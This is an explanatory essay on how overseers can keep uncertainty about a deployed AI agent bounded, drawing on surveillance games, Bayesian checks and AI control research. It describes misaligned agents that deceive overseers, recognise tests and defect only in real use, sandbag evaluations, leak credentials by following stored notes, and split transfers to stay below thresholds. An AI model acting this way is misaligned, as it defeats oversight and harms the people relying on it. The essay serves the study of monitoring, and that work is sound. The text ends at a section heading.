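# Keeping Uncertainty About a Deployed AI Agent Within Bounds

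## Two aims of oversight: catching a fault once and staying informed

An AI agent is an AI model, together with its instructions, memory and permissions, that takes actions over many steps through tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. Its overseer consists of the people and tools responsible for knowing what it is doing and for intervening. Overseers commonly test an agent before it enters service. Keeping uncertainty about the agent within bounds is a problem for the weeks and months afterward, and incidents with AI agents in 2026 made it a practical one. The overseer has to work out how to keep knowing roughly what the agent is doing and aiming at, how good that knowledge can be, and what to do if it loses that knowledge.

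Suppose a medical practice uses an agent for scheduling, reminders and correspondence. On Monday the agent passes a thorough set of tests and starts work. Over the next month it saves notes from several hundred exchanges with staff and patients, the practice connects it to the billing system, and the supplier of the underlying model replaces it with a newer version. On day 30 the practice manager asks the overseer what the agent is like now. The overseer's test report describes an agent that had no saved notes, had fewer tools and ran on an older version of the model.

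### What a month of work does to a test result

The best evidence on how much an earlier result still counts concerns memory. In *Remembering More, Risking More*, Al-Tawaha, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how ordinary memory affects an agent's safety when nobody is attacking it. When they ran an email agent on a real mailbox from Enron, an energy company then nearing collapse, violations accumulated with or without memory because the emails themselves were growing more sensitive. Counting violations over time would therefore have been a misleading measure of memory's effect. Instead, they replayed more and more routine work into the agent's memory, stopped at intervals, and gave the agent the same 40 requests each time, once with the memory and once without.

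In simulated offices, memory designs that search widely through the history ended up with memory-caused violations on roughly 30 to 50% of requests, while a design that recalls only recent exchanges mostly stayed between 10 and 20%. These rates come from a fixed test set and shouldn't be expected in an actual office, but the upward trend matters for the overseer. The same team also tested agents with access to files and credentials. In one illustration, a developer asks for a health-check script, and the agent saves a note about the workflow, then follows it in a later session and exposes credentials. Violation rates rose with the amount of routine material in memory in all seven combinations of model and platform tested, and no agent flagged the unsafe behaviour.

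An agent can change even if its model stays the same. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) simulated deployments of 50 to 200 sessions and found that agents lost details when they rewrote their notes, confused similar entries, and answered with outdated values. When the researchers replaced the model that maintained the memory, some memory systems lost facts they had previously held, while others were almost unaffected. The paper also found that an answer can be fluent and well formed even when the memory no longer supplies the value it needs, so someone who oversees an agent by reading its replies can miss the fault.

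The practice may not even learn that its model has changed. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) points out that providers can update a hosted model without changing the endpoint, the address that a customer's software calls. Earlier studies that it cites found newer versions doing worse on particular tasks while doing better on average. *Silent Updates* (2026) asks whether an outsider can match the model now in service to a published safety evaluation, and whether the provider repeats and republishes the evaluation after an update. If not, the overseer may have a good test result for a model that is no longer in use.

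Chance makes all these changes harder to detect. The same agent may act differently when given the same task twice, so one strange action on day 30 could reflect a real change or just chance. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats this as partly a record-keeping problem, because a provider that cannot replay the agent's tool choices and memory updates cannot tell ordinary variation from a real change. Monday's tests had some value, but they measured an agent that has since changed, and the overseer doesn't know by how much.

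### What counts as success

Whether that matters depends on what the overseer is watching for. It may be misalignment, which means that the agent's behaviour aims at something other than what its developers and users want. The mismatch can be as small as chasing a good score instead of doing the job well, or as large as deceiving the people in charge. Researchers in "AI control" design safeguards for a model that might work against its overseer.

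In one-time detection, the overseer aims to catch a misaligned agent at least once, after which the task counts as done. In bounded uncertainty, the overseer aims to keep uncertainty about the agent below a ceiling for as long as it is deployed. The ceiling is the highest level of uncertainty, or the highest probability that something is wrong, that the overseer accepts.

The contrast is clearest in robotics. In *Synthesis of Surveillance Strategies via Belief Abstraction*, Bharadwaj, Dimitrova and Topcu (2017) consider a robot that has to keep track of a moving and possibly hostile target. Much earlier work treated such problems as a search that ends once the searcher detects the target. Bharadwaj et al. call this "too restrictive" for many applications, because the robot often has to maintain a certain level of information about the target's location indefinitely. They express such requirements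 in temporal logic, a formal language for stating what must always hold or keep recurring. Similarly, *Persistent Robotic Tasks* (2011) notes that tasks such as monitoring ocean temperature or city traffic "can never be completed" because the environment keeps changing.

The same month of oversight can succeed by one measure and fail by the other. Suppose the overseer of the medical agent checks nothing for three weeks, then on day 22 catches it sending patient records to the wrong address in pursuit of its own aim. This is a success as one-time detection, though a late one. As bounded uncertainty, it may have failed by the end of the first week, when the overseer could no longer say with confidence what the agent was doing. It would have failed just as badly if the agent had behaved perfectly, because the overseer's knowledge would still have lapsed. After the detection, the practice will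 repair or replace the agent, and someone will have to stay informed about the one it then uses.

One-time detection makes sense when the fault doesn't change. If the misalignment is in the model itself and every copy shares it, the developer can learn something about all the copies from one clear detection, and evidence gathered in March still applies in June. The case for one-time detection weakens as more of the trouble comes from things that change during deployment, such as the memory, permissions and model version, because evidence about them becomes outdated. The choice between the two aims therefore depends largely on whether the thing being observed stays the same, and the findings on memory and updates suggest that a long-running agent mostly doesn't.

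### State and intent

Knowing what an agent is up to means knowing both its state and its intent. Its state is the facts about it at a given moment: its version, memory, permissions, location and current activity. Its intent is what its behaviour aims at. An overseer with good records can look up much of the state, but has to infer the intent from what the agent does.

An entry in the practice's log might show that the agent opened a patient's billing file at two in the morning, which is a fact about state. The agent may have been finishing a delayed invoice, following an outdated note in its memory, or collecting data it should not have been collecting, and the entry is consistent with all three. The agent's actions before and afterwards will help to distinguish these explanations, though perhaps not completely.

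An agent can cause harm without bad intent, as the one that exposed credentials by following its own note did, and an agent that behaves consistently can still have bad intent. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) devised twelve measures of reliability in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* and applied them to 15 models. They tested whether an agent behaves the same way on repeated runs, copes with altered conditions, can tell when it is likely to fail, and fails without serious damage. They deliberately left out value alignment, and rightly, because an agent could score very well on consistency while pursuing the wrong goal every time.

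An agent might also conceal its intent. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller et al., 2026), a review from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, notes that some models have detected that they were being evaluated, which raises the suspicion that they behave differently in tests than in real use. The review also cites warnings that a system aware of monitoring could mislead overseers about its intentions. An overseer may therefore be able to set a tight ceiling on uncertainty about the agent's state but have to accept a looser one for its intent.

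### Belief, and what a clean check does to it

To tell whether uncertainty is below a ceiling, the overseer needs a way to represent it. The simplest is a belief set, the list of possibilities that the observations have not ruled out. In an example from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the target stands on square 18 of a grid and can step to square 17, 19 or 23. Of these, the robot can see only square 19. If the target moves and does not appear there, the belief set is squares 17 and 23, and it tends to grow with each further unseen move.

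A belief set treats every remaining possibility alike. This is a serious limitation for the log entry at two in the morning, where an unfinished invoice is much more likely than theft. A belief is the set of probabilities that an overseer assigns to the possible states or intents, given everything observed so far. The overseer uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities when new evidence comes in.

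The evidence comes from checks. A check is any act that yields information about the agent, such as reading a transcript, running a test or inspecting a log. Its detection probability is the chance that it raises an alarm when something is wrong, and its false-alarm rate is the chance that it raises an alarm when nothing is. Write p for the probability, before the check, that something is wrong, d for the detection probability and f for the false-alarm rate. After a check that comes back clean, Bayes' rule gives

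probability that something is wrong = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Now assume, purely for illustration, that the chance of something being wrong with the medical agent on Monday morning is 5%, that the check has a detection probability of 0.8, and that it never raises a false alarm. The check comes back clean. The new probability is

0.05 × 0.2 / (0.05 × 0.2 + 0.95) = 0.01 / 0.96, or about 1.04%

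Of 1,000 such agents, 50 would be faulty, and the check would catch 40 of them and miss 10. The other 950 would all pass, so 10 of the 960 agents that pass would be faulty, or 1.04%. A clean result therefore reduces the risk that an agent is faulty from 5% to about a fifth of that.

The overseer has to get the 5% starting probability from somewhere other than Bayes' rule, and a different starting probability gives a different answer. The 0.8 detection probability may also be wrong. If a misaligned agent can recognise the check and behaves well for as long as it lasts, the detection probability for that agent is zero, and no number of clean results changes the probability the formula gives for that kind of misalignment.

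The 1.04% describes the agent as it was on Monday. If an overseer assumes that any fault was there from the start and never changes, each independent clean check lowers the probability of a fault, until an alarm goes off. But for an agent that takes on new memory, tools and models, the probability falls at each clean check and rises again during the gap before the next one. Whether it stays under the ceiling depends on how long the gaps are and how fast the agent can go wrong, and Monday's calculation doesn't include either.

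### Where the ideas come from

Several older fields have worked on parts of this problem. Search and patrolling theory has mostly studied one-time detection. In *Patrolling games* (Alpern, Morton and Papadaki, 2011), a guard moves around a network of places, an attacker picks a place and a time, and success is measured as the probability of intercepting that attack. Estimation theory deals with tracking a quantity that changes between measurements. *An Optimal Control Approach to the Persistent Monitoring Problem* (Cassandras, Lin and Ding, 2012) looks for the movements that minimise uncertainty about an area that must be revisited repeatedly. Auditors examine a sample of transactions and work out how large the errors in the whole set of accounts could be, which bounds uncertainty about that period but not the next. Nuclear inspection has elements of both aims. The International Atomic Energy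 Agency's *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) lists the detection of diverted material among the agency's objectives. It also describes how seals and cameras preserve "continuity of knowledge" while the inspector is away, by keeping an unbroken record that nobody has moved or altered material already verified.

No single established theory joins these literatures for AI agents. Rao and colleagues concluded from three workshops with more than 250 participants and a review of 87 papers that best practices, validated methods and even a common vocabulary for monitoring deployed AI are still "nascent". Their open questions include how often to monitor and how to approach monitoring over the long term instead of incident by incident. They also cite Kemell and colleagues' suggestion that usable methods may already exist in "relevant research that is simply framed differently", which is a fair argument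 for borrowing from research on patrols and inspectors.

*Governing What You Cannot Observe* (2026) describes a system that tracks an explicit uncertainty term while an agent runs, partly by measuring how far the agent's use of tools has shifted. It cites a simulation by Rath of 847 workflows, in which drift typically began after about 73 interactions. This simulated figure may not apply to a medical practice at all, but an agent handling several hundred exchanges a month would pass it well before day 30.

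The borrowed methods will need some adapting. The robot's target moves on a known map, and a nuclear inspector knows what plutonium is and can measure it, but an agent's overseer has no complete list of the agent's possible aims. Even the belief set, the most modest of these tools, therefore has to start from a guessed list.

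## Stating the aim: what must be known, how precisely and when

To keep uncertainty below a ceiling, a designer must first decide what the uncertainty is about, how much is acceptable, and whether the limit applies at every moment or only now and then. In the surveillance game that Bharadwaj and colleagues devised for robots, the designer has to settle these points in advance, and the game is small enough to follow by hand.

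### The surveillance game

A robot and a target take turns moving on a grid, with the target going first. The robot sees the target only when no obstacle blocks the straight line between them, while the target always knows where the robot is. This game of one-sided partial information deliberately favours the target. A strategy that works against an opponent who sees everything also works against one who sees less or isn't hostile. Such a strategy should appeal to an overseer who can't tell whether an AI agent has bad intent.

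The robot updates its belief set after each of the target's moves. If it sees the target, the set shrinks to the target's square. If it doesn't, the robot lists every square the target could have moved to from any square in the old set, then removes the ones it can see. In the grid from the previous section, the robot knows the target starts on square 18, and the target moves unseen to 17 or 23. After one of the robot's possible replies and a second unseen move, the belief set is 16, 18, 22 and 24.

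The robot can also learn from not seeing the target. On one route through the same grid, it walks from the upper part to the lower part without seeing the target, and can conclude that the target is on square 10, because the target would have come into view if it were anywhere else.

Requirements in this game use a condition p_k, which is true when the belief set contains at most k squares that the robot can't currently see. If p_1 holds, the robot knows exactly where the target is, and if p_5 holds, it has narrowed the target's position to at most five squares.

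### Three objectives

Bharadwaj and colleagues reject "eventual detection" as the aim partly because the robot needs to stay informed indefinitely, and partly because it may have other work. If the robot has to keep visiting some goal, it may never be free to catch the target, but it can still track it. The overseer of the medical agent is in a similar position, since the practice wants its appointments booked and won't halt the agent every time someone wants a closer look.

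In temporal logic, □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually", so □◇ means that at every point there is a later point at which the condition holds. The first line of the table is the older search goal written in this notation, and the other two lines are the objectives that Bharadwaj and colleagues study.

| Objective | Symbols | On the grid | For the medical agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect eventually | ◇ seen | The robot sees the target at least once | The overseer catches the agent misbehaving at least once |
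| Always at most k | □p_k | The list of unseen possible squares never exceeds k | The overseer never has more than k explanations of the agent's behaviour still open |
| Return to at most k again and again | □◇p_k | The list may grow, but it always shrinks back to k or fewer | The overseer may lose track, but always narrows the explanations down again |

The choice between the last two matters even on the small grid, where the target can reach 22 squares. The robot can keep its list to five squares forever, whatever the target does, but it can't always keep the list to two. Exactly one side has a winning strategy in a game of this kind, and here the target has one that forces the list above two. The robot can still get the list back down to two infinitely often, which a designer who tried only the permanent version would have missed.

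A specification can combine both requirements, for example □p_5 ∧ □◇p_2, which means that uncertainty never exceeds five and repeatedly returns to two or below. Bharadwaj, Dimitrova and Topcu (2019), in *Distributed Synthesis of Surveillance Strategies for Mobile Sensors*, worked out which combinations add anything. Two permanent ceilings amount to the lower one, and a permanent ceiling of two makes a requirement to return to five redundant. The useful combination is a loose permanent ceiling with a tighter recurring one. This is probably the right starting point for an AI agent as well, because the overseer always knows roughly what is going on and regularly finds out precisely.

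But the recurring objective sets no deadline, which is a serious weakness. An overseer who regains a clear view after a day, then after a month, then after ten years still satisfies □◇p_k, as long as the clear view always returns eventually. *Promptness and Bounded Fairness in Concurrent and Parameterized Systems* (2019) treats this as a general limit of ordinary temporal logic and adds a "prompt-eventually" operator, which requires some fixed bound on the wait. No such bound is generally possible, however, if part of the system can suffer unlimited delays. An overseer therefore generally can't guarantee a deadline on knowledge unless there is also a deadline on the delivery of logs.

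Engineers who study detectability, which is whether an observer can work out a system's state from the events it produces, include a deadline in the definition. *Complexity of Deciding Detectability in Discrete Event Systems* (2017) defines a system as "strongly periodically detectable" if there is a fixed number n such that, from any point in any run, the observer can determine the current state at least once within the next n observations. Because this deadline is counted in observations rather than hours, an agent that produces few log entries could meet it and still leave its overseer ignorant of its state for weeks. A deadline for an AI agent should therefore also have a limit in clock time.

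Dividing the work among several overseers causes another problem. In the 2019 paper, Bharadwaj and colleagues imagine two sensors, each responsible for its own region, that together must repeatedly narrow the possibilities to five squares. One sensor has ten possibilities on even turns and three on odd turns, and the other has the reverse. Each regularly gets down to three, but never at the same time as the other, so the joint list never gets down to five. Two teams that separately review the medical agent's emails and its file access could fail in the same way while both report that they regularly catch up.

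### What the guarantee costs

A belief set can be any collection of squares, so each square added to the map doubles the number of possible belief sets. The small grid, with 22 squares, has about 4.2 million, and a 10 by 15 grid has around 2^150, which is more than any existing tool can handle.

Bharadwaj and colleagues get around this by grouping squares together and tracking only which groups the target might be in. On the larger grid, where the robot had to keep regaining the target's exact position while also patrolling a goal square, seven groups gave a game of 278 states, which their software solved in 237 seconds on a laptop processor. With twelve groups the paper reports 4,346 states and 810 seconds. (The formula behind the first figure, 150 + 2^7, would give 4,246 for twelve groups, so one of the printed numbers may be a slip.)

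In a second case, a drone had to follow another drone among buildings, and the software found a strategy in 210 seconds using six groups. In the paper's prose, the aim is never to have more than 30 possible locations for the target, but the printed formula requires only that the number repeatedly return to 30 or fewer. The prose is the better guide because it matches the reported behavior of the drone, which stayed close to its target. The robot in the first case, which had to regain exact knowledge but could choose when, let the target out of sight until its belief set covered every square out of view, and then went searching. Staying within 30 locations at all times therefore restricted the watcher's movements more than repeatedly getting back to one.

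Coarse groups can make the robot's list of possible squares longer than necessary, but the list still includes every square where the target could be. Suppose the groups are the rows of the small grid and the target could be on square 17 or 23. Those squares lie in the bottom two rows, so the robot has to treat all ten squares in those rows as possible. If a strategy keeps this longer list within the ceiling, the true list is within it as well.

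Bharadwaj, Ly and colleagues (2019) point out in *Strategy Synthesis for Surveillance-Evasion Games with Learning-Enabled Visibility Optimization* that failing to find a strategy with coarse groups doesn't show that none exists. The 2017 method therefore retraces every apparent win for the target using exact lists. In one example, the robot appeared to have broken a ceiling of five when the software used groups, but the exact list contained only four squares. When an apparent win proves false, the software splits the groups where the error arose and tries again. On the small grid, six rounds produced eleven groups, which were enough to prove that the ceiling of five could hold.

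An overseer who sorts an agent's possible activities into categories is using the same kind of grouping, and it is easy to get wrong. The method is safe only because it counts every member of each group. A dashboard showing that the agent is doing either billing or correspondence may appear to give a belief set of two, but if each category covers twenty different explanations, some of them bad, the set has forty members.

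### From squares to an AI agent

To use any of this, the overseer first has to list what the agent might have been doing. For the billing file opened at two in the morning, the list already has three items: finishing a delayed invoice, following an outdated note, and collecting data for its own purposes. The overseer might add obeying an instruction that reached the agent in a patient's email, opening the wrong file by mistake, and making its completion figures look better.

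A single number k is a crude ceiling for such a list, because some confusions matter much more than others. The practice must know whether the agent was sending an invoice or collecting data, but it can do without knowing whether the agent opened the file for an invoice or by mistake. In *On Verification of D-Detectability for Discrete Event Systems*, Balun and Masopust (2019) study a requirement, introduced earlier by Shu and Lin, that rules out only specified confusions. The designer names the pairs of states that the observer must be able to tell apart, and the requirement is met whenever the observer's list doesn't contain both states of any named pair.

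The aim could combine named pairs with a deadline, requiring the overseer to separate the innocent explanations from the dangerous ones at least once in every n observations, but this combination is hard to verify. Balun and Masopust proved that a computer can check quickly whether a system lets the observer keep the named pairs apart permanently after some starting period. If the observer has to separate them only periodically, no fast general method of checking exists unless two classes of problem that researchers generally believe to be different are the same. With only six explanations, a computer can still try every possibility. For a detailed model of an agent with many tools and a large memory, the designer may have to accept a simpler requirement in order to know that the logs can meet it.

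The game's guarantee is weaker when the target is an AI agent, first because the overseer has a guessed list of explanations instead of a complete map. If the truth isn't on that list, the evidence may rule out every explanation but one wrong one, and by the measure p_k the overseer then knows everything. Adding "something else" to the list helps only to a limited extent, because no observation can contradict it. It therefore never leaves the belief set, and the overseer can reach a ceiling of one only by concluding that something unknown is going on.

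The robot's sensing is also perfect, and the 2019 paper on several sensors explicitly assumes no false positives or negatives. An AI agent's overseer has less reliable evidence. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) describes monitoring as a signal detection task, in which a person has to pick out real problems from a stream of cues, and notes that monitoring suffers when the cues are hidden, delayed or scattered across systems. If a log can be wrong, a single misleading entry may lead the overseer to remove the true explanation from the belief set. But if the overseer never rules out an explanation on imperfect evidence, the set will never shrink.

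The usual remedy is to replace the list with probabilities. According to *Temporal logics and formal synthesis for robot planning and control* (2026), a review of the field, requirements or guarantees have to become probabilistic once the observations contain random noise. Jones, Schwager and Belta (2013), in *Distribution Temporal Logic*, supplied a language for such requirements. It can express conditions on the observer's belief, such as "the variance of the estimate is below v", and on the true state, such as "the system has not entered a failure mode". Their procedure takes a completed run and calculates the probability that the run met the requirement. It covers only goals that a system can achieve in finite time, so it can't check that a condition holds forever. *Belief Space Planning for Risk Signal Temporal Logic via Mixed-Integer Convex Programming* (2026) explains that planning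 with probabilities stays mathematically awkward even when the movements, measurements and conditions are all linear, because the uncertainty itself changes nonlinearly.

Knowledge of how the target moves is the hardest thing to replace. On the grid, the target can move only to a neighbouring square, so the belief set grows gradually and the robot has time to react. The robot's speed also helps. It could cover up to three squares in a turn in the first of the larger cases, and it moved four squares for every one of the target's in the later paper by Bharadwaj, Ly and colleagues. Nobody has a comparable map for an AI agent. An update to its model or one bad note in its memory could take it from any item on the list to any other, so in the worst case the belief set includes every item again after a single unobserved step. An agent may also take many actions while a human reviewer reads about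 one.

*Belief at Risk* (2026) shows what people do in practice when they lack these ingredients. It treats an AI agent as a process with hidden states and updates a belief about them. The list of states is finite and chosen before the experiment, and an assumption about how states persist or change replaces the map. The proper calculation also requires knowing how likely each piece of evidence is in each state. This is rarely possible in a business setting, so the method uses a language model's assessment and gives it reduced weight to limit overconfidence. This is reasonable engineering, but the resulting probabilities are only as good as the guesses behind them. Unlike the robot's strategy, which works whatever the target does, a probability calculated from assumed moves can fail if the agent chooses different ones.

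A probabilistic ceiling also needs a period. Banerjee and Raju (2026), in *CENTRY*, a proposal for monitoring deployed AI systems, write the aim as

Pr[every risk stays within its budget for the next T steps, given what is known now] ≥ 1 − δ

where a risk is an expected amount of harm, the budgets are limits chosen in advance, and δ is the chance of failure that the overseer will tolerate. They present this as an objective and not as something a monitoring system automatically achieves. It requires well-calibrated estimates of the chance of a breach, and interventions that can actually bring the risk back down.

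The phrase "for the next T steps" makes the requirement much stricter than one that covers a single day. Suppose each day has an independent 1% chance of a breach. The overseer can then be 99% sure of getting through any one day without a breach, but the chance of getting through 30 days is only 0.99^30, or about 74%. To be 99% sure of 30 days without a breach, the overseer would need the daily chance to be no more than about one in 3,000.

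### Why low uncertainty is not safety

With probabilities in place, the overseer can measure uncertainty by entropy, which is zero when one possibility is certain and highest when all are equally likely. For a yes-or-no question such as whether the agent is misaligned, with probability p that it is, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

The entropy is highest at p = 50%, where it is 1 bit. It is 0.08 bits at both p = 1% and p = 99%, since swapping p and 1 − p doesn't change the result. By this measure, someone who is almost sure that the agent is misaligned is as well informed as someone who is almost sure that it isn't.

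Suppose the practice's overseer sets an entropy ceiling of 0.29 bits, intending to allow "no more than a 5% chance of misalignment". That ceiling also allows a chance of 95% or more. If bad evidence raises the probability from 50% to 99%, the entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.08, and a dashboard that showed only entropy would turn from red to green. The belief set has the same defect. A list whose only item is "collecting data for some purpose of its own" satisfies p_1, and it also satisfies the named-pairs requirement because there is no other item to confuse it with.

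Entropy also doesn't depend on what the possibilities are. An even split between "sending an invoice" and "sending a reminder" has 1 bit of entropy, and so does an even split between "sending an invoice" and "stealing data".

A ceiling on the probability of something bad deals with these cases, and for a single yes-or-no question it makes the entropy ceiling unnecessary, because a probability below 5% already implies an entropy below 0.29 bits. With more than two possibilities, a low probability of harm no longer guarantees low entropy. If the overseer puts the chance of data theft at 1% and divides the other 99% evenly among eight harmless activities, the entropy is about 3 bits. The agent is probably fine, but the overseer has almost no idea what it is doing, and the 1% may be little more than their initial estimate. A design therefore needs the entropy ceiling to ensure that the overseer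 is informed, and the probability ceiling to ensure that the information indicates a low risk of harm.

The second ceiling should be on harm, which differs from misalignment because a well-meaning agent can still leak credentials, and a misaligned one may go a week without doing harm. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a limit that applies while the system is running. Before each action, a guardrail estimates the probability of harm and rejects the action if that probability is too high. This is difficult because several theories of what is going on may fit the data but imply different probabilities of harm. Bengio and colleagues compare this to a committee in which one unknown member is right, where averaging the votes can give the wrong answer if that member is in the minority.

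Their solution is to look for a theory that is both plausible and alarming. In an example with assumed numbers, the medical agent wants to email 200 records to an address it describes as an insurer's.

| Theory | Probability of the theory | Chance of harm if it is true | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| The request is routine | 90% | 0.1% | 0.09% |
| The agent is following an outdated note | 8% | 5% | 0.4% |
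| The agent is sending the records to an outsider | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

The average chance of harm is the sum of the products, about 1.7%, which is below a 5% ceiling. The cautious rule instead uses the 60% estimate from the third theory, which has the largest product, so the guardrail stops the email. Bengio and colleagues prove that if the data are independent samples from a fixed source, the true chance of harm never exceeds this cautious estimate after enough samples. They also derive a bound for data that aren't independent, but it holds only with a certain probability.

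These proofs assume that the true theory had a nonzero initial probability. If nobody thought of that theory, the bound may fail no matter how much data comes in. This is the same problem of an incomplete list, and neither ceiling protects against it.

### The case for each aim

The best argument for one-time detection is that overseers can pool their evidence about copies of the same model. Suppose 1,000 medical practices use copies of a model that all share a fault, and a week of checks at each practice has an independent 1% chance of exposing it. Each practice learns little from a clean week of its own, but the chance that at least one practice exposes the fault that week is 1 − 0.99^1000, or more than 99.99%. A single detection may justify withdrawing the model everywhere, including from practices whose checks found nothing wrong.

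Searching for one clear example also has practical advantages. It doesn't require a complete list of states, a map of moves or a starting probability. And a company or regulator can act more easily on a transcript of an agent deliberately deceiving its user than on a report that an estimate has risen from 4% to 6%.

It is hard to know what to conclude when the search finds nothing. Bengio and colleagues object that evaluation-based strategies give no safety guarantee in that case. With the numbers above, a clean week at all 1,000 practices would be strong evidence against a shared fault, but only if the 1% figure is right and the checks are independent. If every practice uses the same check and that check always misses the fault, a thousand clean results provide no more evidence than one.

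A continuing bound suits harms that build up from innocent-looking steps, as well as agents that change. *Governing What You Cannot Observe* gives the example of a $4,800 transfer, which is unremarkable by itself. Five in a row to the same destination may be an attempt to stay below a reporting threshold, and by then $24,000 has gone. The agent had permission for every transfer, and nobody had changed its code. An overseer looking for one flagrant act might never notice the problem. The paper's rule allows an action only when the agent's estimated capacity to act correctly exceeds a bound on the unobserved risk by a set margin. The rule is sensible but unproven, since the paper leaves measuring its performance to later work. The paper also acknowledges that the bound may need additional terms for some forms of deceptive alignment, in which a system only appears to share its developers' goals.

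The continuing bound is also inadequate when there are many agents. If each of the 1,000 practices keeps the probability of misalignment at 1%, each meets a strict ceiling, but on average ten agents are misaligned. If the fault is in the shared model, there is instead a 1% chance that all 1,000 are misaligned at once. These situations call for very different precautions, but a ceiling for a single agent doesn't distinguish between them, so someone has to set a separate ceiling for the whole group.

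For most deployed agents, the continuing bound still seems the better main aim, but it can make an overseer complacent about everything outside it. When Bharadwaj, Ly and colleagues gave a robot only the task of keeping track of its target, it tended to stand still, since that was often enough. The area it saw at each step that it hadn't seen recently averaged 0.8% of the map. They then had the robot choose, from the positions it could safely reach without ever breaking the tracking requirement, the one that would reveal the most unseen ground. The average rose to 3.4%.

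An overseer can divide a budget of checks in the same way, first setting aside those needed to stay under the two ceilings, then using the rest to look for faults that aren't on the list.

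## Measuring how much a check can reveal

An overseer with a limited budget of checks needs to know how much each one is worth. The measure is the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of a result if something is wrong divided by the probability of the same result if nothing is. With probabilities written as odds, Bayes' rule becomes one multiplication:

odds after the check = odds before the check × likelihood ratio

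Monday's clean result had a likelihood ratio of 0.2, so it cut the odds of a fault from 1:19 (5%) to 1:95 (1.04%). A result with a ratio of 1 doesn't change the odds, however much work the check took.

The log entry from two in the morning has a ratio close to 1, because an agent finishing an invoice and an agent collecting data would both have opened the billing file. Checking whether the patient has an unpaid invoice takes a minute and might distinguish the two explanations better. If the patient has one in 90% of cases where the agent is finishing an invoice and in 10% of cases where it is collecting data, then finding one multiplies by nine the odds that the agent was finishing an invoice rather than collecting data.

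### When two agents leave the same record

Sometimes there is no such fact to look up. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety document, discusses a model that does badly on a test of its abilities. An overseer would struggle to tell from the model's actions alone whether it failed on purpose or couldn't do the task.

There is a limit on what anyone can get out of such a record. Let V be the largest difference, over all possible sets of records, between the chance that an ill-intentioned agent produces a record in the set and the chance that a well-intentioned one does. (Statisticians call V the total variation distance.) Any check amounts to raising an alarm on some set of records, so

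detection probability − false-alarm rate ≤ V

If V is 0.3, a check that catches 80% of ill-intentioned agents must also raise an alarm on at least 50% of well-intentioned ones. If V is zero, an alarm is equally likely for both kinds of agent, so no amount of monitoring can tell them apart.

*The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested the case where a check can reveal nothing. The researchers built agent sessions so that both kinds of agent were equally likely to produce any given transcript, then asked language models, acting as monitors, to tell the agents apart. Accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% as the sessions grew from 2 turns to 64. The task became possible when the monitors instead got a pair of transcripts and a rule for comparing them, but two of seven monitors that were nearly perfect on short sessions were barely better than chance on long ones. Their short-session results did not predict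 this, so an overseer should measure a monitor on sessions as long as the real ones.

An overseer who can't get better evidence about the agent's intent can still look up its version and permissions and bound the damage it could do before someone checks, because none of these depend on intent. Suppose the medical agent can send at most 20 patients' records a day without approval, and a member of staff reviews the outgoing mail every evening. Then at most 20 records can leave by that route before somebody notices, whether the chance of bad intent is 1% or 50%. This works only if something outside the agent enforces the limit. It also covers only the harms that someone thought to limit, so an agent could stay within 20 records and still cancel the wrong patient's operation.

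### What a clean test means if the agent can recognise tests

The likelihood ratio of a clean test depends on what a misaligned agent would do during the test. *AI Testing Should Account for Sophisticated Strategic Behaviour* (Kovařík, Petersen and colleagues, 2025) works this out for an imaginary coding assistant. A company runs the assistant on 1,000 tests and deploys it for 10,000 uses only if every test comes back clean. Before testing, the chance that the assistant is misaligned is 50%. On each input, it can comply by writing secure code or defect by writing code with a security hole.

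In the simplest version, a misaligned assistant defects on 1% of inputs whatever the circumstances. It would pass all 1,000 tests with probability 0.99^1000, so a clean result reduces the odds of misalignment from even to less than 1 in 20,000. A clean result is much less reassuring in the other versions, where the assistant can act strategically.

| What the misaligned assistant can do | Chance that it passes all 1,000 tests | Chance of misalignment after a clean result | Average defections in 10,000 uses, if deployed |
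|---|---|---|---|
| Defects on a fixed 1% of inputs | 0.004% | about 1 in 23,000 | 100 |
| Recognises every test | 100% | 50% | up to 10,000 |
| Can't tell tests from real use | 37% | 27% | 10 |
| Sees a clear sign of real use in 1% of uses, and no signs in tests | 100% | 50% | 100 |

(The third column applies Bayes' rule to the paper's model. The 1% in the last row is an assumed figure.)

An assistant that can't tell tests from use must defect at the same rate in both. If deployment is worth nothing to it unless it defects, its best rate is about 1 in 1,000, which gives it a 37% chance of passing the tests. Raising the number of tests to 10,000 would hardly change that chance, because the assistant would lower its rate of defection. After a pass, the overseer would still put the chance of misalignment at 27%, but the average number of defections in deployment would fall from ten to one.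 In this model, further testing makes a misaligned assistant defect less often but gives the overseer little more evidence about whether it is misaligned.

The last row is the worrying one. Each input either looks neutral or contains what Kovařík and colleagues call a "smoking gun", something that could appear only in a test or only in real use. If smoking guns are common enough in real use, the assistant does best to comply on every neutral input and wait for proof that it is in real use. It then passes every test, so a clean result has a likelihood ratio of 1 and more tests don't help. If smoking guns are instead common in tests and rare in real use, a neutral input is probably real, so the assistant defects on neutral inputs and the tests may catch it.

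This model assumes that the assistant keeps no memory between inputs, but the medical agent does. Its memory holds several hundred notes about real patients, which are a strong sign of real use, and Monday's tests lacked that sign. Testing a copy of the agent with its current memory would remove the difference, but the medical practice would then have to protect a second copy of the patient data.

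Kovařík and colleagues also consider an assistant with a third option, which is to pursue its own aims as far as it can without any risk of detection. The evaluator can't tell this from complying, so a misaligned assistant never has a reason to comply honestly. They describe all these models as basic illustrations and warn against reading too much into results that hold only in the model. The numbers for a real agent could be quite different. But the models do give an overseer good reason to keep two detection probabilities for the same test, one for faults like bugs and outdated notes and one for strategic misalignment. Bugs and outdated notes don't depend on whether the agent thinks it is being tested, so a clean test is decent evidence against them. It should count for much less against strategic misalignment, unless the overseer can show that the test was hard to tell from ordinary work.

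### Estimating detection with planted cases

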